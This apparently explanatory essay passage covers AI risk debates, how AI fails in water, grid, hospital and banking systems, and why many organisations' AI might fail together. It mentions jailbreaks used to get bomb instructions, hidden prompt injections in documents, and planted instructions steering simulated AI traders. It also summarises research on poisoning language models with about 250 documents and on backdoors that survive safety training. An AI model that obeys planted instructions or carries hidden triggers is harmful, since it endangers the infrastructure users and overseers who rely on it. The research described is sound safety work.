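Sometimes security researchers are the ones thinking about the future, while their critics want to see present harm. For example, researchers have used jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, to obtain instructions for making bombs. Critics replied that the instructions were too crude to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues answer that a safeguard anyone can break has failed, regardless of the damage today, and that studying the failure now prepares people for models whose answers would be dangerous.

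The amount of proof people demand should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) uses an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency department treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court demands stronger proof and lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

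He illustrates the difficulty with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, whose destruction after launch in 1986 killed seven people. NASA's managers had been aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Neither group had data from thousands of launches, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

One objection to Price's principle is that it would let anyone demand any precaution by imagining a bad enough disaster. Price replies that this objection applies to tiny probabilities, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But many critics think the experts' numbers have no basis, so this reply won't satisfy them. The principle is a good reason to investigate a severe risk before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't settle how much a hospital or a government should spend on prevention.

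### From malicious use to "AI security"

Discussions of long-run safety and present-day misuse have shared people and institutions for years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, examined how criminals and states might exploit the technology. The co-authors included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Allan Dafoe, who also wrote about the dangers of much more advanced systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute that November with what eWeek describes as a mandate to explore every kind of AI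 risk. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists its priorities as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The research institute AI Now saw this as a turn towards defence and national security. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The institute's remit therefore covers fewer kinds of harm than before, but still includes both misuse and loss of control.

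### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics think that discussing longer-run risks is itself harmful. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises their argument that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes is unavailable to people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups.

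In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that many people who warn of an AI apocalypse are sincere. But he thinks their warnings can obscure fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. He thinks they can also serve as advertising, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. He objects to unexplained probabilities of extinction, and thinks that saying a model has "gone rogue" understates its maker's responsibility. In the Hugging Face case, he cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that OpenAI had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

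The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. A hospital's head of security could make a similar complaint if the board used its one hour a year on AI to discuss extinction and never discussed the hospital's unpatched scanner.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The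 researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The third study found a smaller rise, which could have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they were testing.

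One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third study was larger and found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect limited to Britain. Overall, the experiments are fairly good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

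People can worry about long-term and near-term risks at once, but budgets and legislators' time are limited. A committee that spends its only free afternoon on extinction can't also hold a hearing on hospital security. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure spending, staffing or legislation, or study the effects of years of news coverage. The immediate harms they discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and they don't mention cyberattacks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the study as proof that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

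The evidence about politicians is much weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians did not stop addressing present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

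Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning up training data, which a developer worried about losing control of AI might think nearly useless. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, call the scarcity behind such trade-offs a "false appearance". Public concern may not be scarce, but a hospital with one security specialist plainly has to choose what that person works on. The British institute's decision not to focus on bias was also a real choice about scarce staff, but it mostly benefited work on crime and national security, so it is a poor example of concern about extinction crowding out everything else.

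The worry about who gets to define the field is better founded. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if "AI safety" covers only future catastrophes, experts on present harm will lose their place in political discussions, and companies can talk about safety while resisting rules that would bind them now. Campaigners also have a practical reason to avoid such a narrow focus. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

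### How present harms can feed larger ones

The distraction argument depends on present and future harms being separate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the two are partly the same problem. They use the idea of an existential risk factor, something that would not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to deal with. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

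Some researchers describe several ways that AI already in use in 2022 could contribute to long-term risks. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, which can spread false information and deepen political divisions. A divided public that distrusts its government may then refuse vaccines or quarantine in a severe pandemic. Governments can use AI surveillance to make a repressive regime very hard to remove. Rivalry over AI can push states or companies to skip safety work, which would matter far more if they were close to building human-level AI. Only the last of these involves people losing control of an AI system.

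In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, cyberattacks play a modest role, raising existential risk only by worsening relations between states. If AI makes attacking easier than defending, governments have more reason to fear one another, and a crisis between nuclear powers becomes more dangerous. Volt Typhoon's preparations to disrupt American power and water fit this description well, but a ransom attack on one hospital does not, however much it harms patients.

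The paper shows that such routes are plausible but gives no probabilities, and it is presented as a first step. It also predates capable AI agents and leaves out a more direct route that now looks important, the theft of an unreleased model. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in 2026 never reached the unreleased model, but a thief who stole one might be able to run it without its safeguards or its developer's monitoring. A security team and a safety researcher would want the same protections on the same computers, although the security team would treat the theft as an ordinary break-in with a valuable target and the researcher would treat it as a way for people to lose control of advanced AI.

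## How can AI fail inside power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks?

AI can also cause harm without an attack, when the people running a service give it a task and it does the task badly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the rush to install AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The study argues that more is at stake this time. It says an AI failure at a bank might produce an unneeded fraud alert, but a failure in a utility's control system could cut off power or water.

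*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop that CSET held in June 2024, makes a similar comparison and points out that network connections let utility staff run equipment remotely but also give attackers a way in. Unlike an internet connection, an AI system can do damage without an attacker, and how much it can do depends largely on how much authority people have given it.

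### One water company, four degrees of control

A hypothetical water company serves 60,000 people. Its pumps lift treated water to a tank on a hill, and the water runs down from there to the town. One hot evening, the tank's level sensor sticks at three-quarters full while the tank drains fast because half the town is watering its gardens. The company's AI uses the sensor's wrong reading.

Suppose first that the AI only advises staff, and it recommends leaving the pumps off until midnight, when electricity is cheaper. Nothing happens until the operator on duty acts, so her attention is the main safeguard. She knows how hot the day has been, may wonder why the tank level hasn't dropped, and can check the flow meter. If she follows the advice without checking, which is more likely if it has been right for the past 300 evenings, the tank runs low.

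Next, the company uses AI to sort its alarms. Control rooms often receive more alarms than anyone can read. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that even regular weather sets off large numbers of them on a power grid. That evening, a gauge in the highest street in town reports low pressure, which is the first true sign of trouble. The AI compares this with the tank reading, classes the gauge as faulty and puts its alarm at the bottom of a list of 200. The operator never sees the alarm, which makes this error harder to catch than bad advice. A colleague who reads the low-ranked alarms might find it. Otherwise, the company will hear from customers whose taps have slowed to a trickle.

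Later the company lets the AI act unless somebody stops it. The AI announces that it will shut down two pumps in ten minutes, and the operator can object. If she spends those ten minutes on the phone about a burst main, the pumps stop, whereas they would have kept running when the AI only gave advice. Even if she objects, the AI may already have queued other changes, such as closing a valve or reducing the chlorine to match the lower flow. Her order has to cancel those changes too, as the trade publication Water Online points out in *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. If it cancels the pump change but not the chlorine change, the pumps will send the town water with too little disinfectant.

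Finally, the AI controls the pumps directly and adjusts them every minute, without first proposing the changes to an operator. By the time the operator notices a problem, the tank may be nearly empty. As the pressure falls, fire hydrants may stop working and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes through leaks, so the company may have to tell the whole town to boil its water. Because people react too slowly to be the main safeguard, the company needs equipment that works independently of the AI, such as a float switch that starts the pumps whenever the water drops below a certain mark.

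The American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, make the same distinction in their guidance for infrastructure operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved in the decisions.

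A company can drift from one arrangement to the next without much debate. If an operator has approved the AI's last 300 proposals, her manager may reasonably ask why she still has to approve them. But 300 good proposals made on ordinary evenings are little evidence of how the AI will behave when the sensor sticks.

### How the AI goes wrong

The water company's AI failed because it had false data. Sensors break, lose their calibration and freeze in winter, and CISA notes that it is difficult to collect good readings from equipment spread over a wide area. Someone could also falsify the readings. Robert M. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that groups linked to states and criminals have been stealing configuration files and alarm data from industrial sites to learn how to disrupt them. (Lee runs the industrial security company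 Dragos and is not the Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute.) An intruder who knew which readings an AI relied on might be able to mislead it without taking control of a pump.

AI can also fail when its data are accurate but conditions are unlike any in its training. Texas faced such conditions in February 2021. According to Kroposki, the state's electricity demand normally peaks at about 57 gigawatts in winter, and planners' extreme case was 67. Record cold pushed demand to 69. AI did not cause the planners' underestimate, but a model trained on earlier Texas winters would have had no example of such a day. It might still have produced a forecast that looked as precise as any other.

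A power grid's customers can change, as well as the weather. NERC (2026), the organisation responsible for the reliability of North America's grid, issued an alert about "computational loads" such as AI training and cryptocurrency mining. It found that grid companies had long experience with ordinary demand but generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. The alert is not about AI in control rooms, but a forecasting model trained on the old pattern of demand would have the same difficulty.

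Slow changes are harder to notice. If one of the water company's pumps wears out gradually and delivers two per cent less water each year, after five years it delivers about a tenth less than when new. A tank that the AI expects to be full by morning is then noticeably below full, though no single day looked wrong. Engineers call this drift, and it can also happen when a company changes its treatment process or a new housing estate opens. Retraining the model on recent data helps, but somebody has to notice that it needs retraining. If the recent data come from a period when a sensor was faulty, the new model may be worse than the old one.

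Language models can also produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. An operator might ask an assistant for the highest safe pressure in a seventy-year-old water main and get a plausible figure for a different kind of pipe. Staff can compare a forecasting model's number with what happens next, but the first evidence of this mistake may be a burst pipe. CISA states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Prompt injection is another danger. If an AI can change the pump schedule, a hidden instruction in a contractor's maintenance report could cause it to do so when it reads the report.

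An AI that is right nearly all the time can still raise mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose a model checks 200 pumps every day, and 20 faults develop over a year. The model catches 18 of them, but it also raises a false alarm on one per cent of its checks of healthy pumps, or about 730 times a year. Only about one alarm in 42 is real, so staff will probably stop investigating carefully. For this reason CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. It also warns that alarm errors can distract staff and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

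### Why a pump is less forgiving than a spreadsheet

An AI error in operational technology can cause physical damage, which is harder to undo than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. If AI closes a large valve too quickly, the water behind it stops suddenly, and the resulting pressure wave can split a pipe. "Safety" in this field therefore means physical safety, and engineers usually protect it with simple devices whose behaviour they can predict.

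AI can also fail by responding too slowly. A two-second delay that an office worker would hardly notice can be too long for a controller that balances a machine, which may have only a fraction of a second to act. Even the right command can do damage if it arrives late. CISA notes that AI may not meet these limits, and that sending the data to a distant cloud service can add further delay.

A power company can't turn a city's electricity off and on again to fix a fault, and a hospital can't pause a ventilator while it installs an update. According to Crichton and colleagues, operators in energy, water and communications have only limited windows for taking systems offline. These operators also find it hard to test AI properly before installing it. A full test on physical equipment can be prohibitively expensive or technically impossible, and it could cause real damage, such as flooding a treatment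 works. Simulations help, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

Randomness also makes many AI systems harder to test. A traditional controller follows fixed rules, so engineers can check that the same inputs always produce the same command. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, which may then answer the same question differently each time. Crichton and colleagues found that this fits badly with the rules infrastructure companies are used to, which tend to require certainty about what a system will or will not do. An AI supplier can instead offer a probability of failure, such as the chance of overfilling a chemical tank, and a regulator then has to decide how small it must be.

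Industrial equipment that has run for decades is hard to patch and hard to connect to AI. Old machines often record little data, or store it in formats that no other system can read, so engineers have to add sensors and translation software, each of which can fail, before AI can use them. Robert M. Lee expects a market correction at some point and asks what operators would do if an AI supplier's product disappeared overnight. A water company would still own a working pump, but it might no longer have the old control program or anyone who remembered how to set it up.

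### Finding out what happened

If a water company's pumps stop and nobody knows why, the cause could be a failed motor, an employee's mistake, an intruder, or a command from the AI system. The company needs to know which, because restarting the pumps is sensible after a brief electrical fault but dangerous if an intruder is still in the system.

Robert M. Lee argues that many industrial companies already can't answer this question, because they monitor their office networks but keep few records of what happens among their pumps and controllers. AI makes the problem worse by adding decisions that may be hard to explain. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and recording its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them apart from the actions of staff and other machines.

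Dragos, which sells security monitoring, reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Companies that can afford such monitoring probably also have better security staff, so monitoring may not account for the whole gap. The figures concern attacks, not AI failures, but investigators need records in either case and can't create them afterwards.

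### What is in use

In 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit examples of generative AI in operational technology. Older forms of AI were common elsewhere. Some companies had used AI to scan security logs since the 1990s, and others used it to forecast demand or detect fraud. But official reports were often unclear about the kind of AI involved, or whether a use was real, planned or only possible. The researchers could not tell how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water used AI, or for what.

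Some power companies have moved further since then. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a trial at California's grid operator, in which AI agents analyse planned outages and make recommendations to staff. EPRI (2026), an American electricity research institute, has released a tool that picks out the most urgent grid alarms and answers operators' questions in plain English. Both systems support staff, but Robert M. Lee writes, without giving numbers, that early adopters elsewhere are moving AI from supporting roles into direct control, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms.

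Water companies seem to be further behind. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) reports that 2 per cent of utilities use AI at scale, based on a survey of 100 professionals. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but the true share is unlikely to be very high. The equipment maker Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* cites 107 utility-led AI projects worldwide in 2025, though some may be only trials. More ambitious products are already on sale. In June 2026 RLCore (2026) announced software that keeps learning while it adjusts a treatment plant's performance alongside the existing controls.

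Hospitals and financial companies adopted AI earlier. In 2024, 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records, according to government figures. In a survey that year by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of British financial firms said they used AI. More than half of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous.

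Pendleton and colleagues claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and other critical services, which is hard to judge from these figures. The claim is more convincing for forecasting, which companies have done with AI for years, than for direct control. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many pumps, valves and switches AI can operate without approval, and that count would be a better measure of the danger than the share of companies that use AI.

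### Failures on record

Hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence of failure, because researchers can compare an AI's predictions with what happened to the patients. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those who developed sepsis. Its maker, the health-records company Epic, objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That may be fair, but hospitals without the staff to tune it could still face similar errors.

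The same university hospital had switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had made its patients so different from those in the training data that the model was producing spurious alerts. This ended reasonably well because doctors were still diagnosing patients themselves and could do without the AI. About a third of the banks that the Bank of England surveyed later that year also reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse.

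Financial failures can be much more serious than an unneeded fraud alert. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program was ordinary software, not AI, but it had direct control and acted faster than staff could work out what was wrong. A bank that gave AI the same authority would face the same risk. Pendleton and colleagues are right that a dry pipe is worse than a false alert, but they are comparing a mild failure at a bank with a severe one at a utility.

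AI can contribute to outages by giving companies urgent repairs to make, even when no AI system running a service malfunctions. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, several airlines, JPMorgan Chase and others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* reports that the apparent cause was companies' efforts to patch flaws that AI had found.

Public records do not reliably show how often AI fails in power and water systems. Crichton and colleagues found in 2024 that companies had well-established ways to share information about cyberattacks but not about AI failures, and that it was unclear what would count as an AI failure. A water company whose AI misjudged a tank level might record the error as a sensor fault, and a company with poor monitoring might never learn that AI was involved.

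### The case for using AI anyway

People also make mistakes in control rooms. An operator eleven hours into a night shift may overlook a pressure gauge that a model would monitor as closely as any other. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that AI can help its staff make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. It therefore makes sense to compare a control room that uses AI with the same room without it, counting the errors that tired people make now.

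Early detection of faults may be the strongest argument for using AI in these systems. In WaterWorld's survey, 44 per cent of organisations managed their equipment reactively, which generally means repairing things after they break. A model that detects unusual vibration in a pump could give staff weeks to order a part. In a hypothetical example from CISA, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. These are only targets, but they show what a company might gain from AI that doesn't control any equipment. If a prediction is wrong, the company may replace a part too early.

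Retirements are another reason for utilities to adopt AI. Xylem reports that 30 per cent of American water workers are expected to retire by 2030. AI could help their less experienced replacements, although it could also give them fewer chances to learn the job. Small utilities may benefit most, since they can't afford specialists to watch for faults and intruders all night. Crichton and colleagues argue that such companies must not fall behind in using AI for cyber defence, even though they have the least money and expertise to install it well.

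Most of these benefits come from AI that advises staff or sorts alarms. Giving AI direct control makes more sense when people can't decide fast enough, but ordinary automation already handles many of those decisions. CISA therefore asks operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI.

If operators do choose AI, CISA recommends sending data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI permanent access to that network. Where AI does affect equipment, operators should set limits beyond which the system reverts to ordinary automation or manual control, and should know how to bypass the AI. Staff should practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a separate gauge or the sound of a machine. At the water company, that means keeping the float switch and testing it regularly, because a switch that nobody has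 tested for ten years may also be stuck.

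## Why might many organisations that use AI fail at the same time?

If one water company's AI misjudges a tank level and the pumps stop, neighbouring companies can lend engineers and send tankers of drinking water. But they can't help if they use the same AI and their own pumps stop the same evening. Correlated failures like these can therefore do much more harm than the same number of failures spread over many years.

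### A hundred utilities

If each of a hundred utilities has a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year, one utility fails per year on average. If the failures are also independent, meaning that a failure at one utility doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, the chance that exactly *k* utilities fail in a year is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of a hundred. No utility fails in about 37 per cent of years, and four or more fail in only about 2 per cent. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 8 in 100 million.

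Now suppose all hundred utilities run the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it stops every copy, causing all hundred to fail. The expected number of failures is still one a year, but the chance that ten or more fail together is now 1 per cent, about 130,000 times higher. A manager who looks only at her own utility would see no difference, because its risk is 1 per cent either way. The difference matters to those who must cope with all the failures at once, such as a government or an insurer.

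Real systems lie between these two cases. Utilities that use the same model still have different pumps, sensors and staff, and some operators would catch an error that others missed. But even a small shared risk makes simultaneous failure much more likely. If nine-tenths of each utility's risk came from its own equipment and staff and one-tenth from a flaw in a common model, the chance of ten or more failing together would be about 1 in 1,000, roughly 13,000 times the chance if failures were independent.

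### What organisations share

The most obvious reason is that many organisations rely on the same AI models. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of general-purpose models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it. A hospital and a water company might buy different products from different sellers without knowing that both run on the same model. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends that operators keep inventories of the AI they depend on.

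Organisations that use different models may still run them in the same cloud provider's data centres. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. The think tank calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. A bank and a hospital that used different models could both lose their AI if they relied on the same damaged facility.

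A shared update can make many organisations fail together much faster than most attackers could. In the best-known case, on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security program, which watches customers' computers for intruders. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the program expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, which crashed the computers. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked. The program uses machine learning to detect threats, but this was not involved in the crash.

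Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. The effects were much wider than that share suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, checked which American hospitals' internet services had stopped responding and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent). Of the 1,098 services they examined, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies.

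Most of the hospital services came back within six hours, but about 8 per cent were down for more than two days. CrowdStrike could not repair the crashed computers over the internet, so someone had to fix each one in person. The hospitals studied all used the same brand of patient-records software. Because the researchers measured the outage from outside the hospitals, they could not tell how well staff had worked around it or whether any patients were harmed.

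An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can also change it for every customer at once. CrowdStrike now releases its updates in stages, so it can stop a bad one before most customers receive it. This works less well for subtle faults than for crashes, which people notice immediately. For example, an AI update that makes a model slightly worse at judging tank levels in very cold weather could pass every stage in summer and cause trouble everywhere in January.

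### Different models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may fail together because they learned from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set, each question had one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

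Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. A wrong answer can be tempting, so students who don't know the right one might also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Tests also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, but the models agreed on some of these because the test was flawed.

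The utilities would also need to know how often one model is wrong when another is. The figures from Kim and colleagues show only how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some idea of the missing figure. It reports a test of 15 models in which at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on about one question in 60. If their mistakes had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had got half the questions wrong.

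People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different programmers had written independently to do the same job. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Hiring a second supplier therefore doesn't guarantee independent failures, whether or not the suppliers use AI.

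Having one AI check another is a common safeguard, but it is less effective when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a utility's second model also accepts a stuck sensor's reading, its approval adds little protection.

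These tests are good evidence that models from different companies are not fully independent, but they don't show how much of a utility's risk is shared. None of them involved pumps or power lines, and answers to multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how a model would perform in a control room.

### The same reaction to the same signal

Systems can also fail together when each responds sensibly to the same event. On 22 July 2026, a fault occurred on a single transmission line in the area served by Dominion, an American power company that supplies much of Virginia. Data centres there switched about 3,800 megawatts of demand to their back-up power, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. It was the largest such event that PJM, the region's grid operator, had experienced. Wharton (2026), who works for PJM, says in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the likely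 cause was the way the data centres' equipment responds to changes in voltage.

Each data centre disconnected to protect its own machines, but because they all left the grid together, power stations were suddenly producing far more electricity than customers were using. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the rules allow, but also had to lower the voltage. Two similar events, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each involved about 1,500 megawatts. According to NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss*, grid operators had not anticipated the simultaneous loss in the 2024 event. The growth of AI is one reason there are so many data centres, although no AI decided to disconnect in any of these cases.

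Financial markets are vulnerable to shared reactions too, and here researchers have tested AI directly. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They separated each model's trading into a part that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, they tend to cancel out when many models trade. If they are correlated, some of the effect always survives:

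variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Here σ² measures how much one model's remainder varies, *N* is the number of models trading, and ρ is the average correlation between their remainders, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. The researchers put the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so adding more models could remove at most about half the variance.

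Ross and colleagues found that more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and Kim and colleagues also found that better models behave more alike. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. The Ross study found no clear difference when models shared a maker, but its 21 pairs of models were too few to rule out a modest effect.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary news, the AI traders kept the price closer to the share's true value. Then the researchers gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the share's stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the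 simulation, traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the news was harmless.

The result is less surprising because the false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the models would follow planted instructions, as in prompt injection. It also involved only one imaginary share, and each simulated market used only one AI model. But it shows that AI that makes a market more accurate on ordinary days can make it less accurate when every trader receives the same bad information.

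### Failures that somebody plans

An attacker could also create a shared flaw deliberately, by adding harmful material to the data from which a model learns, which is called data poisoning. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

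In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Britain's AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size to produce nonsense whenever they saw a trigger phrase, although 100 were not. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

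For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. One determined person could publish 250 documents, but would still have to get them into the training data.

Making a model produce nonsense is much simpler than making it quietly shut down pumps. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than today's frontier models. The study shows that the first step of such an attack is easier than people had thought, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a model in use.

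Someone inside an AI company, or a government with power over one, might not need web documents to plant a backdoor in a model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that poisoning the later stages of training requires access that ordinary web users lack. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors deliberately trained into models survived later safety training.

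This misuse could have a long delay, because an attacker could plant the behaviour this year and wait until a hundred utilities depend on the model. The 1 per cent yearly chance in the example would then mean little, because the attacker could choose when the failure happens, perhaps on the coldest night of the winter. Repairs might also be slow. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that developers may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch. Switching to another supplier would help only if that supplier's model had not learned from the same poisoned pages.

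### When AI and the power grid need each other

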